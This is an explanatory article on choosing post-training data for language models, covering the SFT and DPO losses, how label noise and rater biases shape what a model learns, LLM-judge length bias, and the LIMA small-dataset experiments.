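# Choosing training data for post-training: demonstrations and preference pairs

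## Demonstrations, preference pairs and the meanings of quality

Post-training follows pretraining and turns a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. Much of it uses two kinds of data, demonstrations and preference pairs. A demonstration is a prompt with one response for the model to imitate. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). Developers can write, buy or generate both in large numbers, so they have to choose which to train on. Researchers disagree about what makes a good choice, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because papers use the word "quality" to mean different things.

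### From pretrained model to assistant

A pretrained model has learned only to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush but then drifted to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

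Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step from the one behaviour to the other. It trains the model to raise the probability of the responses in a set of demonstrations. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token of the response, given the prompt and the earlier response tokens. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03. Most of the loss comes from the least likely token. Roitman (2026),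 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and Lambert both explain that the training code masks the prompt, so the average includes only response tokens and the model learns to answer users rather than predict what they will ask.

The formula does not depend on whether the response is true. A false answer with the same token probabilities as a true one has the same loss, and training pushes the model toward it just as strongly.

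### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a user writes: "My recipe says 180 °C. What is that in Fahrenheit?" Four responses might come back.

| | Response | Character |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 °C is 356 °F. If your dial moves in steps of 25, set it to 350. | Correct and usable |
| B | 356. | Correct, curt |
| C | Great question! Step 1: multiply by 9/5, which gives 342. Step 2: add 32. Your oven should be at 374 °F. Happy baking! | Friendly, well laid out, wrong (180 × 9/5 is 324) |
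| D | Ovens differ a lot, so it is best to check the manual. | No answer |

The prompt makes a good demonstration with A and an acceptable one with B, though B teaches a different manner. Training on the prompt with C would teach the model both the tidy layout and the bad arithmetic.

The same four responses also give six possible preference pairs, since a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. OpenAI collected comparisons this way for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who supplied demonstrations for an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts and, for a separate set of 33,000 prompts, ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt.

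Those pairs differ in what they can teach. A over D has a large quality gap, meaning a large difference in judged quality between the chosen and the rejected response. A over B has a small one, and some users would reverse it. B over C pairs a correct answer with an attractive but wrong one, and a hurried labeller may well mark it the wrong way round. Neither C nor D is a good response, so the label depends on whether the labeller minds a wrong answer more than an empty one. Lambert notes that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and holds that models can still learn from such pairs if the labels are sound. The rule for forming pairs matters too. UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a lower-rated one chosen at random. If A were rated highest, that rule could never produce B over C, the only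 pair here that teaches the model to prefer correct arithmetic to charm.

Responses also differ in their source. The four responses are on-policy if the model in training produced them, and off-policy if a person or another model did. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data also call it on-policy when it comes from the current family of models, or when only some of the responses in a mixed pool come from the model in training. Two experiments on "on-policy data" may therefore have used rather different data.

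### Who labels the pairs

Labels originally came from people, who often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers, though screened and instructed in detail, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the label on more than a quarter of comparisons depended on who gave it.

A reward model is a cheaper substitute for human judgement. It is a language model modified to output a single score $r(x, y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers train it on labelled pairs so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people would prefer. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores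 two points higher has an 88% chance. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of their labellers at a time, the models predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. One labeller predicts another's preferences about as accurately, and it is hard to see how a reward model could do much better on labels of this kind.

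The third option is an LLM judge, a language model that follows written instructions to score or compare responses in place of a person. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to be influenced by the length or order of the responses. But Lambert reports that GPT-4 and similar judges are known to favour long responses and responses that resemble their own. Such a judge might well prefer C to B.

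### The DPO loss

The older way to use preference pairs was to train a reward model first and then to improve the language model against its scores by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

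$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over its pairs. In each pair, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to a whole response, and $\sigma$ is the same function as before. The loss measures change relative to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy that is normally the model as it was after SFT. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that reference.

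The implicit reward margin $m_\theta$ measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does, multiplied by $\beta$. Training usually starts from the reference model, so the margin starts at zero and the loss at $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly where the model has the order wrong.

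The implicit reward margin is easy to confuse with the quality gap. The quality gap is a property of the data and is fixed before training begins, while the margin depends on the model and changes at every training step. The formula doesn't include the quality gap. A over D and A over B both enter it only as a winner and a loser, even though A is clearly better than D and the choice between A and B is nearly a matter of taste.

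### What "quality" stands for

Correctness is the narrowest sense of quality. A and B are correct and C is not. Judged helpfulness is a rater's opinion of the whole response. A rates higher than B on helpfulness although the two are equally correct, and C may also rate higher than B. A single score often combines both senses. For example, the top grade on a simple five-point scale that Lambert gives means "correct, clear, and notably helpful". Ouyang and colleagues separated the two senses when evaluating their models, using a rating of overall quality from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no marks for invented facts and for failure to follow the instruction.

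Two other senses of quality apply only to a set of examples. A set has a consistent style if its responses are written in a similar manner. A mixture of responses like A and B gives the model no steady pattern to copy. A set has coverage if its prompts vary. Ten thousand temperature conversions, all correct, would be a poor basis for an assistant because they cover only one task.

Fit with the model's existing knowledge depends on both the example and the model. A response that relies on an obscure fact may usefully reinforce that fact in a model whose pretraining data included it, but may train another model to assert things without grounds. If so, no filter that uses only the text can measure this kind of quality. Finally, label reliability is whether a second careful labeller would mark a pair the same way. The label can be close to random even when both responses are excellent.

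Researchers use "quality" to mean different items on this list. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) says it is unclear what constitutes quality in SFT data, then proposes long written-out reasoning as a marker; its high-quality set contains answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens from strong models. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) sums up earlier experiments by equating high-quality SFT data with hard and diverse examples, which is closer to coverage than to correctness. In the theory that Pan, Cai and colleagues present in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a high-quality response is one with a high true reward. Nobody observes the true reward, so experiments have to use a measurable score instead. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) separates more measures than most papers, labeling open DPO datasets for prompt quality, prompt difficulty and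 the reward-model score of each response. The reward-model scores tend to rise with prompt quality, so a developer who filters on one of these measures will also shift the others and may credit the wrong one for the result.

### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in the experiments. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers a model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's own responses on 805 typical user instructions. IFEval measures how well a model follows constraints that a program can check, such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems with a definite final answer. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. It mostly measures knowledge, much of which a model acquires in pretraining, so better post-training data may hardly change the score.

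AlpacaEval is the only one of the four that depends on a judge's opinion, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much style can affect that opinion. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the score if both responses had been equally long. This correction changed the two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the correlation of the model ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

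The correction adjusts only for length, so lists, headings and a warm tone can still raise a model's score. This is a particular problem in experiments on data selection. If one LLM judge picks the training examples and a similar judge scores the resulting model, any preference the judges share will look like an improvement. Judged comparisons can also fail to show which model is better. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared a model after SFT with the same model after SFT and DPO. The two tied on 36.4% of prompts, and the three assessors reached no majority on another 25.3%. The paper calls the gain from the preference data statistically inconclusive.

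### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical analysis of a loss shows what follows from its assumptions, which can be strong. In one theorem, for example, Pan and colleagues treat the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt as independent draws, but in a real pair the labels come from comparing the two. Researchers can use this kind of theory to decide where to look for an effect, but not to determine its size in a trained network.

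Controlled experiments give the best evidence about causes because the experimenter changes one property of the data and holds the rest fixed. This is difficult in practice because better responses are usually also longer. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares whole SFT datasets under the same training procedure, which is a fair way to learn which dataset to use. But whole datasets differ in prompts, sources and length at once, so the comparison doesn't show why one did better. Results from one model size also may not hold at another.

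A comparison with random sampling tests only whether the 10,000 examples a method selects work better than 10,000 drawn at random from the same pool. If they work worse, the method isn't worth using on that pool. A better result is harder to interpret, because the method may have favoured long responses, or the pool may have contained so many bad examples that any filter would have helped.

Researchers who add errors to a dataset on purpose know exactly how many they added, and can plot the damage against that number. The simplest method is to flip labels at random. But real labellers make systematic errors, such as always preferring C to B, and a model can learn these patterns. A model's tolerance of random flips is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate real label noise. Audits count the errors in datasets that people actually use, but without a training run they don't show how much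 those errors harm a model.

Developers' reports are the main source on large models that have gone through a full sequence of training stages. These reports can establish that a recipe produced a good model, but usually not how much the choice of data contributed, because developers typically change many things between versions. Developers also decide what to publish, and outsiders can seldom check the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

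## What the training objectives imply about data

A loss function determines which model fits a dataset best, so some implications of the SFT and DPO losses for choosing data can be worked out without training a model. Arithmetic on cases with two possible answers is enough to derive most of them, though real training usually stops before reaching the best fit.

### SFT copies the mixture

Imagine a demonstration set that contains the oven question many times, with the correct response A in 98% of cases and the friendly, wrong response C in the other 2%. Treat each response as a single token. If the model gives A the probability $q$ and C the rest, the average loss is

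$$-0.98\log q - 0.02\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.98$, where it equals 0.098. A model that gave A a probability of 99.9% would be a better assistant, but its loss would be higher, at 0.139. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the model to reproduce the mixture of answers in the data, including the bad ones.

A small minority has this much influence because each example's gradient pushes on the model in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives that example. At $q = 0.98$, each copy of A pushes with strength 0.02 and each copy of C with strength 0.98, so 98 copies of A exactly balance two copies of C.

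More data from the same source does not change this. In a random sample of 100 demonstrations, the share of bad answers is typically within about 1.4 percentage points of 2%. In a sample of 10,000, it is typically within about 0.14 points. The larger sample gives the model a more precise estimate of the source's error rate, which is still 2%. Extra examples from the same source reduce the variance, which is the part of the error due to chance, but not the bias, which is the part that persists.

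A small set can therefore be better than a large one. Suppose a developer wants step-by-step layouts in 30% of answers. A careful editor writes examples that use them at that rate, while a cheap source uses them 35% of the time. Ten thousand cheap examples leave a typical error of 5 points, nearly all of it bias. The editor's examples have no bias, and about 84 of them reduce the sampling error to the same 5 points. With more than that, the editor's set is better on this property than any number of cheap examples. But an assistant has to learn thousands of properties, and 84 examples cannot cover them all, so the large set may still be better on everything the small one leaves out.

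The 2% is also an average over prompts. If all the bad answers concern unit conversion and no good ones do, the best-fitting model is wrong on every conversion and right everywhere else. Errors accumulate within a response too. If a model goes wrong in 2% of reasoning steps, and the errors are independent, about a third of its 20-step solutions contain at least one mistake.

Developers can make rare errors rarer by lowering the sampling temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If there are two possible answers and the wrong one has a 2% probability, this reduces it to about 0.04%. But it makes errors more frequent when the wrong answer is the more common one.

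### Random flips and systematic errors in labels

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful labeller prefers one response to another, and let $e$ be the chance that a random slip reverses the label. The preference that appears in the data is then

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If clean labels favor the better of two answers with probability $p = 0.9$ and a fraction $e = 0.2$ of labels are randomly flipped, the noisy labels favor it with probability 0.74. The log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, fall from 2.20 to 1.05. A model that fits the DPO loss perfectly has an implicit reward margin equal to the log-odds in the data. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this result and concludes that DPO does not tolerate noise. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, the trained model would give the better answer 90% of the time after training on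 clean labels and 74% after training on noisy ones.

If each label is flipped with probability $e$, and $e$ is below one half, the same response is still preferred, but the observed preference is only $(1-2e)$ times as far from an even split as the true one. For weak preferences, the log-odds all shrink by nearly the same factor. At $e = 0.2$, a true preference of 0.55 becomes 0.53, and its log-odds fall from 0.20 to 0.12. Raising $\beta$ would have much the same effect, so a developer could largely undo the shrinkage by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.06.

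Weaker preferences take more labels to detect. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal $(1-2e)$ times as large requires about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

| Flip rate $e$ | Observed preference when $p = 0.9$ | Log-odds | Labels needed for a weak preference, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
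| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |

At $p = 0.55$, distinguishing the preference from a coin toss by two standard errors takes about 400 clean labels, or about 1,100 at a flip rate of 0.2. At $p = 0.9$, the same flip rate multiplies the number of labels needed by a larger factor, nearly six before rounding, but the counts are small, at three clean labels or about 13 noisy ones. Developers rarely have the same pair labelled hundreds of times, so in practice a model pools evidence from many similar pairs.

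Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor for language model training in *Provably Robust DPO*. Their theorem applies to a modified DPO loss that corrects for a known flip rate. It assumes that the log-probability of a response is, up to normalisation, a linear function of its features, and that responses from the SFT model cover those features well. With ordinary DPO, more pairs restore the correct order of the responses, but the learned preference remains weaker than the true one. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) bounds the errors of a wider family of losses, but only for training on a fixed dataset.

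Collecting more preference labels averages out labelling errors only if the errors are random. Suppose labellers favour charm, and they compare response B, which is curt but correct, with response C, which is charming but wrong. If correctness adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing B and C's charm subtracts 1.5, the log-odds are −0.5, so labellers choose B 38% of the time. A million labels would estimate that 38% very precisely but would not remove the bias, and a model trained on them would learn to prefer the charming, wrong response.

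Two datasets with the same error rate can therefore have quite different effects. If 10% of the labels are reversed at random in pairs with a true preference of 0.9, the labelled preference falls to 0.82 for every kind of pair, and the model can still learn the right order throughout. If the reversals all fall on one kind of pair that makes up a tenth of the data, the labelled preference for that kind falls to 0.1, and the model learns the wrong order for it. Liang and colleagues remark that symmetric and asymmetric noise are equivalent for preference data, because swapping the positions of the two responses also swaps the label. This equivalence holds for errors that depend on the position of the responses, but not for errors that depend on their content, such as those caused by a bias toward charm or length.

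### How much each pair counts in DPO

The gradient of the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derived, shows how a mislabelled pair acts during training:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the model's implicit reward for a response. The second bracket is the direction of the update, and the factor in front of it, $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, is the weight of the pair. At the start of training every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, which rises to 0.88 if the pair is mislabeled.

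Mislabelled pairs therefore gain influence as the model improves. If one response is always better and 10% of labels are flipped at random, the flipped labels supply 10% of the total push at the start. Once the model ranks these pairs correctly by a margin of 2, they supply 45% (0.1 × 0.88 against 0.9 × 0.12). The correct and flipped labels balance at a margin of log 9, or 2.20, which is again the best fit because it is the log-odds of a 90% preference. The correct labels dominate at first, so developers who suspect random errors have a reason to stop training early.

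Liang and colleagues warn that the weighting can amplify noise, and they propose a weight that falls when the model disagrees strongly with the label. But a large weight can result from an error in either the label or the model, and the loss on a single pair does not reveal which. For example, a model that has learned to prefer charm will rank C above B, and a correct label of B over C then has a large weight because the model has something to learn from it.

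For close pairs, even a well-trained model may not separate correct labels from flipped ones. Liang and colleagues give an example with a flip rate of 30% and a true preference of 60% for the better response. At the best fit, the model assigns a probability of 54% to a correct label and 46% to a flipped one. If its predictions can be off by 4 points or more, a flipped label may have the lower loss. A developer who deletes the pairs with the highest loss would then discard correct labels along with the errors.

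### The best fit to a set of preference pairs

Pan and colleagues derive the distribution of responses that minimises the DPO loss as a whole. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ for that of rejected ones. Their Theorem 4.3 gives the optimum as

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

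In training on preference pairs, a response gains probability according to the ratio of how often it appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected. Quality matters only through its effect on this ratio. A mediocre response that is usually chosen therefore gains more than an excellent one that is chosen and rejected equally often, because a ratio of one produces no gain.

Pan and colleagues also show that the same distribution minimises

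$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_w) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_l) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The model moves toward the chosen responses, away from the rejected ones, and pays a penalty for leaving the reference model.

They take the theorem as evidence that it would be unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the chosen responses it trains on. In their example, $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. The rejected and reference distributions then cancel, so the optimum is exactly the distribution of chosen responses.

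An example with one right and one wrong answer shows that the best-fitting model can be right more often than the chosen responses. Suppose the reference model gives each answer 50% of the time, the chosen responses are right 60% of the time, the rejected ones are right 40% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the right answer and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for the wrong one. Rescaled to sum to one, these ratios give a best fit that is right 69% of the time and wrong 31% of the time.

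Suppose the preferred answer in a pair is right 60% of the time and the rejected answer is right 40% of the time, independently. The right answer is then preferred to the wrong one in 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), and the wrong one is preferred to the right one in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In the remaining 48%, both sides give the same answer, so those pairs provide no information about which answer is better. Among the pairs whose answers differ, the right answer is preferred 69% of the time (36/52).

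The chosen responses can even be worse than those of the model being trained. If the reference model is right 80% of the time and everything else stays the same, the optimum is 90%, although the chosen responses are right only 60% of the time. SFT on those responses would pull the model down toward 60%. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports cases of this kind, in which SFT on weak responses harmed a model and DPO on pairs of them helped it.

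Pan and colleagues' special case also requires an unusually high $\beta$. They give 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power. If the rejected responses come from the even reference model, so that only $\beta$ differs from their example, the optimum is right 98% of the time instead of 60%. A low $\beta$ turns a modest preference in the labels into near-certainty. SFT would reproduce a 40% share of wrong answers, while DPO's best fit at a low $\beta$ almost eliminates them. But if a bias toward charm makes the wrong answer win most comparisons, DPO's best fit almost never gives the right answer.

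The quality of the chosen responses still limits the model in a weaker sense. The formula redistributes probability among responses that occur in the data and gives no guidance toward a better kind of answer that appears in none of them. The limit therefore depends on which kinds of answers the data covers, not on the average quality of the chosen responses.

Pan and colleagues also conclude that the rejected responses often matter less, because two rejected distributions can differ a great deal where chosen responses are rare and still lead to similar optima. The table illustrates this with the four responses to the oven question, assuming $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives each response 25%. In every row, the chosen response is A 50% of the time, B 40%, C 5% and D 5%.

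| Rejected responses (A, B, C, D) | Best fit (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 10% | 56%, 30%, 3%, 11% |
| 20%, 30%, 10%, 40% | 56%, 30%, 11%, 3% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 38%, 40%, 8%, 15% |

Swapping the shares of C and D among the rejected responses leaves the shares of the correct answers, A and B, unchanged, as Pan and colleagues expect. It also nearly quadruples the share of C, which is harmless only if a wrong temperature is no worse than an unhelpful reply. In the last row, A appears often among the rejected responses and loses its lead. The rejected responses therefore matter most where they overlap with the chosen ones, which happens whenever both come from good models.

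The theorem's assumption of independent draws also affects its numerical predictions. Suppose a reference model that gives right and wrong answers equally often writes both responses, and a labeller prefers right to wrong answers 90% of the time. The chosen response is then right in 70% of all pairs and the rejected one in 30%. With $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts that the optimal model gives the right answer 84% of the time. The actual optimum is 90%, because DPO learns from the labels on mixed pairs, while the overall shares used in the formula also count pairs of identical answers. The formula is a good guide to the direction of the effect, but here it understates the size.

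### Responses outside the data

Pan and colleagues give a strong form of the coverage argument in their Theorem 4.1. If a high-reward response is missing from the preference data, a step of DPO training does not change its probability. They infer that developers should make sure the data include excellent responses, not just clear preferences.

The proof assumes that $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ can change independently for every response to every prompt. A response absent from the data has no term in the loss, so under this assumption its log-ratio stays fixed. But even in a very simple language model, the log-ratios can't all change independently, because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a model with one adjustable score per response gives A 10%, B 60% and an absent response 30%. If training raises A's score by 1 and lowers B's by 1, the absent response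 rises to 38%. If all three had started at a third, it would have fallen to 24%.

A neural network adds a second connection between responses, since they all share its parameters. Training that favours "180 °C is 356 °F" will probably also favour "That is 356 °F", whether or not the data contain it. The effect can also be harmful. The DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two responses in a pair, so it can fall while both become less likely and other text becomes more likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The theorem still holds to the extent that DPO has no direct signal about responses absent from the data. Their probabilities change only through normalisation or generalisation, and may rise or fall.

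Pan and colleagues, again assuming that each response has its own adjustable parameter, show that the probability of a response in the data rises if it wins more often than the model predicts and falls if it wins less often. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons will lose probability if the model predicts a 90% win rate. Adding more pairs in which a good response wins narrowly can therefore lower its probability, even if every added label is correct.

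### When DPO becomes SFT on the chosen responses

The ceiling argument is much stronger if the rejected responses change during training. In Theorem 4.5, Pan and colleagues keep a fixed set of chosen responses, for instance from experts or a stronger model, and draw each rejected response from the model in its current state. For small $\beta$, the gradient is then approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

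where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT loss on the chosen responses, here summed over tokens. The model learns almost as if it imitated the chosen responses, with a light penalty for moving away from the reference model.

While all pairs have a weight near one half, only the chosen responses have a net effect on the model. The rejected responses cancel out because the model generates them in proportion to their current probability. For example, if a model chooses between two answers and is right 80% of the time, right answers make up 0.8 of the rejected responses, and lowering the probability of each one pushes the model toward the wrong answer with a strength of 0.2. Wrong answers make up the other 0.2, and each pushes the model the opposite way with a strength of 0.8, so both totals are 0.16.

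The approximation replaces the weight $\sigma(-m)$ of a pair with margin $m$ by the straight line $1/2 - m/4$. At a margin of 1, the true weight is 0.27 and the line gives 0.25. At a margin of 2, they are 0.12 and zero, so the result is most accurate early in training. A small $\beta$ lengthens this early period, but even with $\beta = 0.1$, a 300-token chosen response reaches a margin of 1 once its average token is about 3.4% more likely than under the reference model, if the rejected response's probability doesn't change.

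In this setting the chosen responses do determine the model's target, and as in SFT, if 2% of them are bad answers, so is 2% of the target. The quality gap also need not stay large. As the model improves, its own rejected responses get better and the gap shrinks, but training still pulls the model toward the chosen responses. With a fixed set of rejected responses, this cancellation fails, and the model also learns from the contrast itself.

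### Learning from two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues ask when that contrast can improve a model that is already better than both sides of the data. They study logistic regression, a simple classifier, in place of a language model. Each input is a random point in a space with $d$ dimensions. The true rule is a direction, and the correct label is 1 for points within 90° of it and 0 for the rest. A model is also a direction, and its accuracy depends only on its angle from the true one. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%.

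A student with 80% accuracy trains on labels from two teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%. For each input, training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's label. Where the teachers agree, the two updates cancel. Where they disagree, the student becomes more likely to give the stronger teacher's label, which is often wrong. If the teachers' errors are independent, the weaker teacher's label is correct in about 39% of disagreements.

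Learning can still succeed because the student moves, on average, along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker one's. Each teacher's direction has a component along the truth and a perpendicular component that represents its mistakes. The components along the truth are 0.59 and 0.31, the cosines of the teachers' angles to the truth, so their difference is 0.28 in the right direction. This difference is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better of the two, however poor both are.

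The subtraction also leaves a mixture of the two teachers' mistakes, and Theorem 6.1 includes a condition to keep those in check. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines for the student, the stronger (chosen) teacher and the weaker (rejected) one. The condition is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle u_0,\, u_c - u_r\rangle > 0$$

where $u_0$, $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the parts of the three directions that are at right angles to the truth. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. The second measures how far the difference between the teachers' mistakes lines up with the student's own. If it lines up closely, training reinforces what the student already gets wrong.

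Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so unrelated mistakes rarely point in the same direction. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% will improve a student with 80% accuracy.

The improvement may be very small. If all the mistakes are at right angles to one another, the student in this example can improve from 80% to about 80.2% at best, and only if training stops at the right time. Unlike DPO's loss, the preference loss in the theorem has no reference model and no weight that declines as the student learns a pair, so the student keeps moving in the same direction. If trained indefinitely, it would end at about 57%, below both teachers. The theorem shows that a weak pair can move a student in the right direction, but it doesn't show that language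 models will gain much from such pairs.

The condition on mistakes is also less likely to hold for language models, because their errors often share causes in similar training data. A mistake that both teachers make does no harm, since the subtraction removes it. Problems arise when the stronger teacher shares a fault with the student that the weaker teacher lacks. For example, suppose a larger model writes the chosen responses and pads them as the student does, while a smaller model writes short rejected ones. The difference between the responses then includes the padding, and training will increase it along with whatever real skill separates the two models.

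## Experiments on small curated sets and large ones

A model trained with SFT learns the errors in its demonstrations, so a small, careful set can beat a large, careless one on whatever the small set covers. How well a small set works in practice depends on how much the model still has to learn. Since 2023, researchers have tested sets of about a thousand demonstrations, first for general chat and later for mathematical reasoning.

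### LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves, and the remaining 50 are lightly edited tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, an academic collection. The paper describes all of these last 250 as written by hand.

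They aimed for varied prompts and a single style of response. From Stack Exchange, they took the top answers to highly rated questions, then dropped any that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, were written in the first person or mentioned other answers. They trained the model for 15 epochs (passes through the set). They chose the final version by hand from those saved between the fifth and tenth epochs, because how well the model predicted held-out text did not correlate with the quality of its answers.

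Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. These figures include ties, so the workers strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases and Bard in 42%.

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more direct evidence about set size. Alpaca starts from the same pretrained model as LIMA and trains on 52,000 demonstrations, yet the workers preferred LIMA more often. But a language model generated Alpaca's demonstrations, so the two sets differ in source as well as size.

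Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the causes with a 7B LLaMA model, asking ChatGPT to grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6:

| Property tested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 2,000 filtered against 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples | Filtered set 0.5 points higher |
| Prompt diversity | 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples against 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question | Stack Exchange significantly higher |
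| Quantity | Increasing amounts of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the smallest set | No improvement |

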